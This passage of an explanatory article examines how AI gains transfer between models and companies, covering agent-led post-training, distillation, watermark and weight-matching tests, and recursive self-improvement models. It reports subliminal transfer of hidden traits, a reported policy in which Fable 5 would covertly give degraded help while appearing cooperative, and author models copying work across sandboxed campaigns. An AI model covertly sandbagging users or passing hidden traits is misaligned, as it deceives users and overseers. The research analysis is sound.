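In round 3, the agents raised the internal score sharply, mostly by training the model on equation puzzles, its weakest area. Its score on those puzzles rose from about 0.65 to as high as 0.82, but the leaderboard score hardly moved. When another trial gave equation puzzles less weight, the internal score on them fell but the leaderboard score did not. The meta agent concluded that the internal test was no longer a good guide to the leaderboard score. For round 4, it asked for changes that might raise the leaderboard score even if they lowered the internal one.

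Shi and colleagues regard this reversal as more important than the final result. It changed how the system searched for improvements, which is what the strict definition concerns. However, the meta agent was sensibly applying rules it had been given, which were to trust the leaderboard over the internal test and to treat a gap between them as a warning.

The model's final score of 0.86 ranked eighth out of roughly 4,000 entries, and the top human entry scored 0.87. Live Science called the improvement modest, although it closed six-sevenths of the gap to that entry. The agents consulted the leaderboard after every round, so the leaderboard score wasn't an independent test. The last two rounds each added only 0.01, and nobody has repeated the campaign. Shi and colleagues also ran the system on Nemotron models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, but there were no human entries for comparison,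 so those runs show only that the process works at those sizes.

The paper doesn't name the language model that powered the agents. Whichever model it was, the design has no step in which the improved Nemotron model takes over the agents' work, so the main gain stays with the recipient.

Several projects have had one company's model post-train another's, with uneven results. In *AutoTrainess* (2026), GPT-5.4 trained four small open models, including two from the Qwen family. On a 30-question mathematics competition, the four models together got 2 of 120 answers right before post-training. The developers' own post-trained versions got 35 right. The versions GPT-5.4 trained got 2 right with one harness and none with another.

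*TrainExplorer* (2026) had more success with programming. On one coding test, it brought a small Qwen model close to the official version's score of 68.9%. On a weighted average of several tests, it scored 35.66, compared with 31.91 for the best rival method. Such gains can be narrow. In *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 post-trains a larger Qwen model with a separate loop for each benchmark, so a high score would show that Claude can train a model for that benchmark, which is easier than making it better in general.

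### How distillation raises the student

In these projects, the improver chooses how to train the recipient. In distillation it can play a smaller part and simply answer questions. Researchers call the model that answers the teacher and the model that learns from the answers the student. The usual procedure for language models is:

1. The student's developers collect questions, such as programming problems.
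2. The teacher answers them, often showing its working.
3. The developers discard bad answers, such as code that fails its tests.
4. They train the student to predict the remaining answers, one token at a time. Whenever the student gives the teacher's next token a low probability, training adjusts its weights to raise that probability.
5. They test the student on new questions to find out whether it has learned a method or only memorised the answers.

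Suppose a solution has three steps, and the student would get them right 50%, 10% and 80% of the time. Its chance of getting all three right is 4%. If training raises these figures to 90%, 70% and 90%, that chance rises to 57%. Most of the improvement comes from the second step, which the teacher supplied and the student rarely found by itself.

In distillation, the teacher's weights don't change, so it gains no abilities. It answers the student's developers as it would answer any customer. The student improves by copying abilities the teacher already has, so repeating the procedure with the same teacher brings smaller and smaller gains. Distillation can therefore help a company match existing models without helping anyone surpass them.

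Filtering makes an exception possible, in which a student model outperforms the teacher that produced its training data. If the teacher solves a hard problem once in ten attempts, the developers can keep the good solution and train the student on it. With enough such examples, the student might learn to solve similar problems more reliably than the teacher. The new information comes from the test that identified the good solution. The teacher's developers could use the same method to train their next model, but this would not improve the current teacher.

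### Subliminal learning

A student model can also pick up traits that nobody meant to teach it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) took a teacher model that preferred owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Harmful behaviour could pass between models in the same way, through data that looks harmless.

The effect appeared only when teacher and student shared a base model, the version of a model that exists before developers shape its behaviour. This differs from ordinary distillation, in which the student learns from the content of the answers, so that a worked solution to an equation can help almost any student. A list of numbers contains nothing about owls, so whatever the student learns from it seems to depend on having started with much the same weights as the teacher.

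The study later passed peer review and appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. According to Nature Asia, the mechanism remains unclear. The traits were also simple, such as a favourite animal or tree, and how more complex ones might pass between models remains an open question.

The original experiments found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and in a Qwen model. A separate study by Schrodi and colleagues, cited in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), found it in Google's Gemma 3. But the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones. If that is right, the effect might be weak or absent when a company trains all of a model's weights. The paper concentrates on open models because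 OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, which makes the explanation hard to check for the GPT results.

Subliminal learning is therefore mainly a concern within a lineage, where a company might use one version of a model to generate training data for another version with the same base. It could also affect two companies that build on the same open model. It seems much less likely when a company distils a competitor's model into one it trained from scratch. In all these cases the transfer can include changes that no capability benchmark would measure, so a successor can score higher and still have inherited something its developers would have wanted to remove.

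### How to tell whether one model descends from another

A developer can build on another company's model by starting from its weights or by training on its outputs. These leave different traces.

Anyone who has both models' weights can compare them to check whether one was copied from the other. Training usually starts from random numbers, so the weights of two models trained separately should match no better than chance, while a fine-tuned copy typically stays close to the original. A developer could disguise a copy by reordering the model's internal units, which moves the weights without changing what the model does, so a careful test also looks for weights that match in a different order. The test can't detect ordinary distillation, because a student model that started from its own random weights will look unrelated to a competitor's model even if that model generated all its training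 data.

Subliminal learning suggests another test for a shared base. An investigator could give the known model an unusual preference, have it write lists of numbers, and fine-tune the suspect model on them. If the preference appeared in the suspect model but not in models known to be unrelated, the two would probably share a base. The investigator wouldn't need access to the suspect model's weights, as long as its developer let customers fine-tune it. But the effect doesn't always appear even when the base is the same, so a negative result would be only weak evidence that the bases differ.

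For distillation, the teacher's company can watermark its model's outputs. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two equal groups at each step, and the model slightly favours one group. Readers don't notice, but a student trained on enough of this text may acquire the same preference.

Detecting that preference reliably takes a large sample of the student's text. In 10,000 tokens from an unrelated model, about 5,000 should fall in the favoured group, and chance will usually move the count by no more than 100. A count of 5,200 would occur by chance only about once in 30,000 tests. With 1,000 tokens, the same 52% share would occur by chance about once in ten tests. These figures assume that each token is an independent draw, which isn't true of repetitive text. Paraphrasing the teacher's answers before training can also weaken the watermark. A student may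 also have picked up the preference from watermarked text on the public web rather than from the teacher's answers.

Without a watermark, investigators can look for similar outputs, such as the same odd phrases, wrong answers or ways of refusing a request. These similarities don't prove distillation, because companies train on much of the same public text, which now includes a lot of AI writing. A model might even introduce itself as a competitor's product when its developer hasn't distilled anything. Investigators should therefore check whether the two models agree more often than unrelated models do.

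Even an accurate test can produce many false accusations when distillation is rare. Suppose a test catches 90% of distilled models and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 200 models, 10 of them distilled, it would catch 9 and wrongly flag about 2, so roughly one accusation in six would be false.

Companies that accuse a rival of distillation usually also have records of who asked their model what. Outsiders can't easily check this evidence, because the accuser holds the records and the rival holds the training data. The questions alone also don't prove that anyone trained on the answers.

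### Who may receive the gains

In June 2026, Anthropic tried to limit what competitors could gain from its models through training data and training code. The report it published with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, quoted by Willison, mentions safeguards against "distillation attempts", which use the training-data route. To restrict the training-code route, Anthropic also announced new limits on requests aimed at frontier model development, such as building systems for large training runs or designing AI chips.

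Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic justified the new limits by citing recent models' ability "to accelerate their own development", and argued that enforcing the ban with technical measures would avoid helping the companies most willing to break it. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

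The safeguards for frontier development were controversial because users wouldn't know they were being applied. Fable 5 would seem to cooperate while giving less effective help, whereas the safeguards against distillation were visible. Anthropic could do this by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it wrote, or fine-tuning the model. *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described Fable 5 as limiting users "in an unprecedented way". Willison objected to a model that silently corrupted its answers to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's own goals. After widespread protests from researchers, Anthropic walked the policy back.

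The AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued that Anthropic's policy didn't fit its stated concern. In posts that Willison also quotes, he wrote that to slow recursive self-improvement, the lab with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI development, while everyone else should have access to it. Then, he wrote, the frontier wouldn't advance "by definition", and no lab would gain too much power. He argued that Anthropic would instead advance the frontier and widen its lead by using its best model for its own research while hindering others. Howard himself doesn't favour a slowdown and would rather make self-improvement as widely available as possible.

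He is right that the policy couldn't slow Anthropic, which could keep all the gains that Claude brought to its own training code. But his alternative, which would make the leading lab stop using its best model while other labs could still use it, isn't guaranteed by definition to hold the frontier still either. The second-ranked lab could use that model to build a better one, which would move the frontier. That lab would then have to stop using its new model, the others would catch up with its help, and the cycle could repeat. His rule would spread the gains more evenly. It might slow progress if the leading lab is much better than the others at using them, but if the others are nearly as good, it could speed progress up, because more labs would be working with the best available model.

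Howard's rule would limit the leading company, while Anthropic's policy would have limited its rivals. Which one slows AI development more depends on how much of each gain other companies can use, and how quickly.

Hidden limits would also have made that harder to find out. If independent researchers had asked Fable 5 to speed up another company's training code and measured a small gain, they couldn't have told whether the model was poor at the task or the safeguard was limiting it.

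## How to measure what passes between systems

Howard's rule and Anthropic's policy are based on different guesses about how much of one company's gains other companies can use. Scoring a recipient before and after it receives a change isn't enough to find out. The score may rise because the improver is good or because the recipient was easy to improve, and it might have risen without the change.

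### A crossed experiment

To distinguish a good improver from a recipient that is easy to improve, researchers could have each of several improvers modify each of several recipients. The table gives invented results for three agents, A, B and C, each of which edits its own harness and the other two. Every edit starts from the recipient's original harness and has the same budget. The numbers are gains in percentage points on tasks that no improver has seen.

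| Improver | Recipient A | Recipient B | Recipient C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Average | 4.3 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 6.3 |

If the researchers had tested only self-modification, they would have seen gains of 9, 8 and 8 and concluded that the agents were about equally good at improving harnesses. The rows show that A is much better at it than C, and the columns show that C is the easiest to improve and A the hardest. A and C gain similar amounts from their own edits because A's greater skill is offset by how hard A is to improve.

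In this example, agents also gain more from their own edits (8.3 points on average) than from other agents' edits (5.3 points). Each agent appears equally often as improver and as recipient within each average, so the 3-point difference can't come from one agent being more skilled or easier to improve.

A smaller version of this test needs only two agents. It adds the two gains from self-modification, subtracts the two gains from editing each other, and halves the result. For A and B, that gives (9 + 8 − 8 − 3)/2 = 3.

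An advantage like this could arise because an agent's edits target mistakes that only it makes, or because its instructions suit the model it runs on. If the model is the reason, a second agent running the same model should benefit just as much, so it would be worth adding one as a fourth recipient.

Real results would be noisier than the table. If runs of the same combination have a standard deviation of 4 points, running each combination once estimates the self-modification advantage with a standard error of 2.8 points, nearly as large as the advantage itself. Running each combination eight times, for 72 runs in total, reduces the standard error to 1 point. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* used part of this design.

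As with transfer ratios, a recipient's starting score affects how much it can gain. In the robot experiments by Bai and colleagues, the skills that started lowest gained the most, but starting scores barely predicted final scores. Repair brought good and bad first drafts up to a similar ceiling, which depended mostly on the task. Large gains may therefore mean only that the recipient started far below its ceiling.

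### Control lineages

A lineage's score can rise over several rounds even if the improver learns nothing, because many systems keep a new version only when it beats the old one. Suppose every attempt scores at random between 20 and 40 out of 45. A single attempt averages 30, but the best of five averages nearly 37.

A control lineage is a parallel sequence of versions, run with the same budget but without the change under test. In the robot study by Bai and colleagues, Claude Code wrote and repaired the skills. As the control, in each round of the controlled campaigns, a separate session wrote the skill without seeing any earlier version. Bai and colleagues tested both lineages on hidden layouts, arrangements of objects that neither had worked with.

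Repair beat rewriting in 26 of 34 rounds, by 15 percentage points on average. But the repair lineage started from the better of two drafts, while each rewrite was a single new attempt. The rewrites also varied widely, from 4 to 44 successes out of 45 within one campaign. Repair mainly made results more reliable from round to round, so its lead over the best of several rewrites was much smaller.

In a second experiment, Bai and colleagues added a lineage that inherited the previous version but not the results of the main development tests. All three lineages could still run some practice attempts of their own.

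| Lineage | Starts from the previous version | Sees the development test results | Extra successes compared with rewriting, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | No | No | – |
| Inherit only | Yes | No | 8.7 |
| Repair | Yes | Yes | 10.2 |

Most of the advantage came from having the previous version, and the test results added only 1.5 successes. The lineages ranked in the same order in all three campaigns, but if they were equally good, any one of these differences would still be in the observed direction all three times about one time in eight.

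This matters for transfer because a company can pass on a finished product without its test results. The inherit-only lineage also started with the author's notes, so these figures suggest that a product and its notes could provide most of the benefit.

The finished skills also worked with another company's model. They succeeded on 148 of 150 new layouts when they ran as code alone, and on 147 of 150 when a cheap DeepSeek model read their descriptions and chose which parts to run. These results don't show how much the skills helped the DeepSeek model, because it wasn't tested without them.

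A control also has to be isolated from the lineage it checks. When Bai and colleagues audited 58 campaigns from an earlier version of their set-up, they found that in five of them the author model had read and copied code, notes or scores from other campaigns on the same machine, so gains had passed between lineages unintentionally. They left those five out of their results and gave each later campaign its own sandbox. Controls also cost money, and in the second experiment the two kinds of control added $174 to the $104 spent on the repair lineages.

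For a transfer between companies, the right control is the recipient without the transfer. Suppose company B adopts company A's harness and its agent's score rises from 40% to 50% in six months. Over the same period, B's engineers keep developing a parallel version without A's harness, and it reaches 47%. So the harness added 3 points. If the parallel version reaches 50% two months later, B could also describe the benefit as a two-month head start.

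### A second-round test

A control lineage can show that a transfer helped the recipient, but not that the recipient has become better at improving AI. Han and colleagues' test for a verified improver gain can be adapted to check this:

1. Researchers keep one copy of the recipient from before the transfer and one from after it.
2. They give each copy the same set of new systems to improve, with the same budget.
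3. They compare how much those systems gain on hidden tasks.

Suppose the transfer raised the recipient's own score by 10 points. The copy from before the transfer then improves the new systems by 4 points on average, and the copy from after it improves them by 5. The recipient passes on the extra point. If the two copies do equally well, the recipient has passed on none of its gain, however large it was.

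The new systems could include the next version of the original improver, which would also test for a return path. Weco AI's ignition test was similar, but it compared an improved agent with a human-built one rather than with the improved agent's earlier version.

The ten points produce only one extra point, but the recipient may go on improving systems for many rounds, so the total gain depends on how long its advantage lasts.

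### The reproduction number

Burtsev's model weighs the further gains that a small gain produces against the rate at which it fades. A gain fades because a lab that gets slightly ahead has already used up some of the easier improvements. Its next ones are a little harder to find, so without feedback its head start shrinks. Better AI works the other way, by making research more productive and adding to the head start. The ratio of the two effects is called the reproduction number, as in the study of epidemics:

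*R* = *χa* / *σ*

- *a* is how much one more unit of AI capability would raise research productivity if the lab could use everything the AI produced.
- *χ* is the share of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches a later system.
- *σ* is how much harder each unit of progress makes the next one.

Suppose one more point of capability could make research 12% more productive, but only half of that benefit survives. The realised feedback, *χa*, is then 6%. If each point also makes the next one 8% harder to get, *R* is 0.75, and the effect of a gain dies out. Now suppose the lab removes some delays in its review process, so 80% of the benefit survives. *R* rises to 1.2 and gains compound, although the AI is no more capable than before.

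In the basic version of the model, more staff or chips would speed up progress without changing *R*. The lab would get feedback sooner but also use up the easy improvements sooner. The threshold of 1 is closely related to the condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive for self-sustaining acceleration.

### Two companies and a return path

When several companies affect one another, Burtsev replaces the single number with a matrix, *K*. Each row is a company that receives gains, and each column is a company that gains come from. The diagonal entries are each company's own reproduction number. The other entries are the transfers between companies, divided by how quickly progress gets harder for the recipient.

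Gains compound across the whole network if the spectral radius of the matrix is above 1. The spectral radius is the average factor by which the total gain grows or shrinks per round in the long run. To find it, one starts with a small gain at every company, uses the matrix to calculate the gains these lead to in the next round, and repeats the calculation with the new gains.

Take two invented companies, A and B, with 0.7 each on the diagonal. If they were isolated, a gain of 1 at either company would lead to a gain of 0.7, then 0.49, and so on towards zero. Now suppose that 0.4 also passes each way:

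| | From A | From B |
|---|---|---|
| To A | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| To B | 0.4 | 0.7 |

If both companies start with a gain of 1, each gets 0.7 from its own gain and 0.4 from the other company's, for a total of 1.1. Each later round multiplies their gains by 1.1 again. The spectral radius is therefore 1.1, so the two companies' gains compound together even though neither company's would alone.

If the 0.4 passes only from A to B, the spectral radius stays at 0.7. This could happen if B trained its model on the outputs of A's model and nothing B learned ever reached A. B would still benefit for a while.

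Suppose A makes a gain of 1 and B starts with none. The two companies' combined gains would be:

| Round | 0.4 passes both ways | 0.4 passes from A to B only |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 0.19 |

After one round, the total has risen 10% in both cases, so an experiment that stopped there couldn't distinguish a loop from a one-way transfer.

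The pair can compound even if the transfer back from B to A is weaker than the transfer from A to B. If both companies have the same diagonal entry, the spectral radius equals that entry plus the square root of the product of the two transfers. With diagonal entries of 0.7 and a transfer of 0.4 from A to B, the pair compounds when the transfer back exceeds 0.225. If either transfer is zero, the other adds nothing to the spectral radius, however large it is.

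Compounding can also be slow. Burtsev's main scenarios assume that an improvement takes six months to feed back into better research. With a spectral radius of 1.1, a small head start would then grow by at most 10% in that time, or 21% a year, however much research the companies did.

In the model, a network whose labs share a lot can reach superintelligence sooner than one with stronger individual labs. Burtsev compares how long several illustrative networks take to get there from artificial general intelligence. In one, the labs share little and the leading lab has a reproduction number of exactly 1, and the transition takes 6.1 years. In another, every company is below 1 and works with 20% less research effort, but they share a great deal, and the transition takes 2.8 years. These times follow from the chosen numbers and are not forecasts, but they show why measuring each lab separately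 could miss a loop.

### What counts as one actor

The result also depends on what gets its own row in the matrix. If every model version has its own row, no loop can appear, because transfers run only forward in time. Version 1 helps build version 2, which helps build version 3, but version 3 can't help build version 1, which already exists. The spectral radius is therefore 0, even if each version brings a larger gain than the last.

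Grouping can have the opposite effect. If A and B merged, the 1.1 from the two-way example would become the new company's own reproduction number. What had been transfer between companies would then count as self-improvement, even if the research stayed the same.

Adding more companies to the matrix can never lower the spectral radius, because the model doesn't allow negative transfers. Someone could therefore favor the conclusion that AI progress compounds by widening the boundary, or the opposite conclusion by splitting the system into smaller parts. Choosing the unit before looking at the data helps prevent this. The company is a sensible unit for testing whether one developer could pull away from the others, while the field is better for testing whether AI progress as a whole compounds.

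Economists can use even larger units, such as whole research sectors. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of sectors in which research and automation in one make research in others more productive. Better software might help engineers design chips, and better chips would let software researchers run more experiments. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined loops are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas, much as Burtsev's gains compound if feedback is stronger than the rate at which progress gets harder.

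In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself. Both results can hold because the estimate concerns current AI, while the simulation assumes full automation of software research, which no company has achieved.

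A network model of sectors can capture spillovers that a study of AI companies would miss, such as those between software and chips. But if it groups all AI companies into one sector, it can't track gains that pass between them. It wouldn't show whether a harness or a set of training data moved from one company to another, or whether the first company got anything back.

### What companies could measure now

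Burtsev chose the numbers in these scenarios because existing evidence doesn't separately identify *a*, *χ* and *σ*. Small errors matter near the threshold. If every entry in the two-way example could be wrong by 0.1 in either direction, the spectral radius could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.3.

Some of the necessary data may be within reach. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and what effects this has. They didn't design the metrics for Burtsev's model, but some of them roughly match its parts:

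| Part of the model | Closest metrics | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| What AI could add to research (*a*) | Trials comparing people, AI, and the two together on research tasks; staff surveys | Test tasks are tidier than real research, and people misjudge their own productivity |
| The share that survives (*χ*) | Defects found in AI-generated work; time researchers spend reviewing it | Companies may define defects and reviews differently |
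| How fast progress gets harder (*σ*) | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score, compared with research staff and spending | The fall in compute has several possible causes |
| Transfers between companies | None | |

Measures such as defect rate only loosely track what passes between AI systems. A low defect rate doesn't show that good work reached the next model, because a company might test an idea successfully and then never use it.

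The cause of a gain on the compute metric is hard to identify. If a company needs half as much compute as last year to reach the same score, the reason could be a better algorithm, better data or a larger training run. The size of the run matters because some methods save more compute at larger scales. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the Transformer architecture was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, in small runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. A company that only increased its training compute could therefore seem to have found a better algorithm.

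Staff numbers are also hard to interpret. A smaller research team might mean that AI has taken over some of the work, or that the company has run short of money. A larger team doesn't rule out automation. Chan and colleagues expect people to become more valuable before full automation, because AI makes them more productive at the tasks that still need them.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) lists figures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish on staff productivity and AI's role in research. Each figure describes work inside one company, so it can help estimate that company's diagonal entry but not its transfers to or from others.

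Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces, a figure that is still missing. Sarma and colleagues include a similar one in their list of unreported figures.

Even a company with complete records would have trouble calculating AI's share of an improvement. Suppose an AI's idea and an engineer's idea would each cut training time by 10% alone, but only by 12% together, because they fix the same bottleneck. AI seems to account for 10 of the 12 points if the company adopts the AI's idea first, but only 2 if it adopts the engineer's first. Averaging the two orders gives 6 points each, which is reasonable, but companies could compare their figures only if they all used the same rule.

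Measuring transfers would also require the records to name the model behind each idea and the company it came from. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect some metrics confidentially, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets and might help show whether gains compound across the field as a whole, but they would hide which company gained from which.

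### Common causes

Two companies, A and B, can improve at the same time without either helping the other. Burtsev lists several ways for gains to pass between them, including scientific exchange, shared software, hiring from the same pool of researchers and access to the same models. Some of these can also affect both companies from outside. If A's researchers publish a method and B uses it, that is a transfer from A to B, but if both companies use a method published by a university, the university is a common cause. An analyst who left out the university could mistake the companies' joint progress for a transfer.

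The same mistake could happen if A and B both used a third company's coding model. Adding that company to the matrix would fix the problem, as long as the researchers knew about it.

Timing alone isn't enough to tell whether B's gain came from A. B might improve a month after A because it copied A, or because its new chips arrived a month later than A's. Comparing B with a third company gives better evidence. Suppose B buys new chips, adopts A's harness, and gains 10 points in a year. Company C buys the same chips, doesn't use the harness, and gains 8. The harness then seems to account for about 2 points, provided that B and C would otherwise have made similar progress. That is a big assumption, because there are only a few frontier companies and they differ in many ways.

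B could learn more by giving A's harness to a randomly chosen half of its research teams and making the rest wait. Both halves would read the same papers, hire from the same pool and use the same chips, so a consistent difference in their results would probably come from the harness. The test would underestimate the benefit if the first half passed on what it learned to the second. It would also measure only how A's work helps B. Measuring how B's work helps A would take a similar experiment at A.

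Gains carried by staff who change employers are harder to measure. A researcher who moves from lab A to lab B brings methods that worked at A, some of which A's model may have suggested. Any resulting improvement at B is a transfer from A, whether a person or the model came up with the methods. But only part of it is AI's contribution, and probably nobody recorded which part.

Competition for compute can turn a transfer negative. If A's success lets it buy chips that B needed, A's gain slows B. Burtsev's matrix has no negative entries, so it leaves this effect out. In the two-way example, if competition for chips cancelled 0.3 of the 0.4 that each company gains from the other, the spectral radius would fall from 1.1 to 0.8, and the pair's gains would no longer compound.
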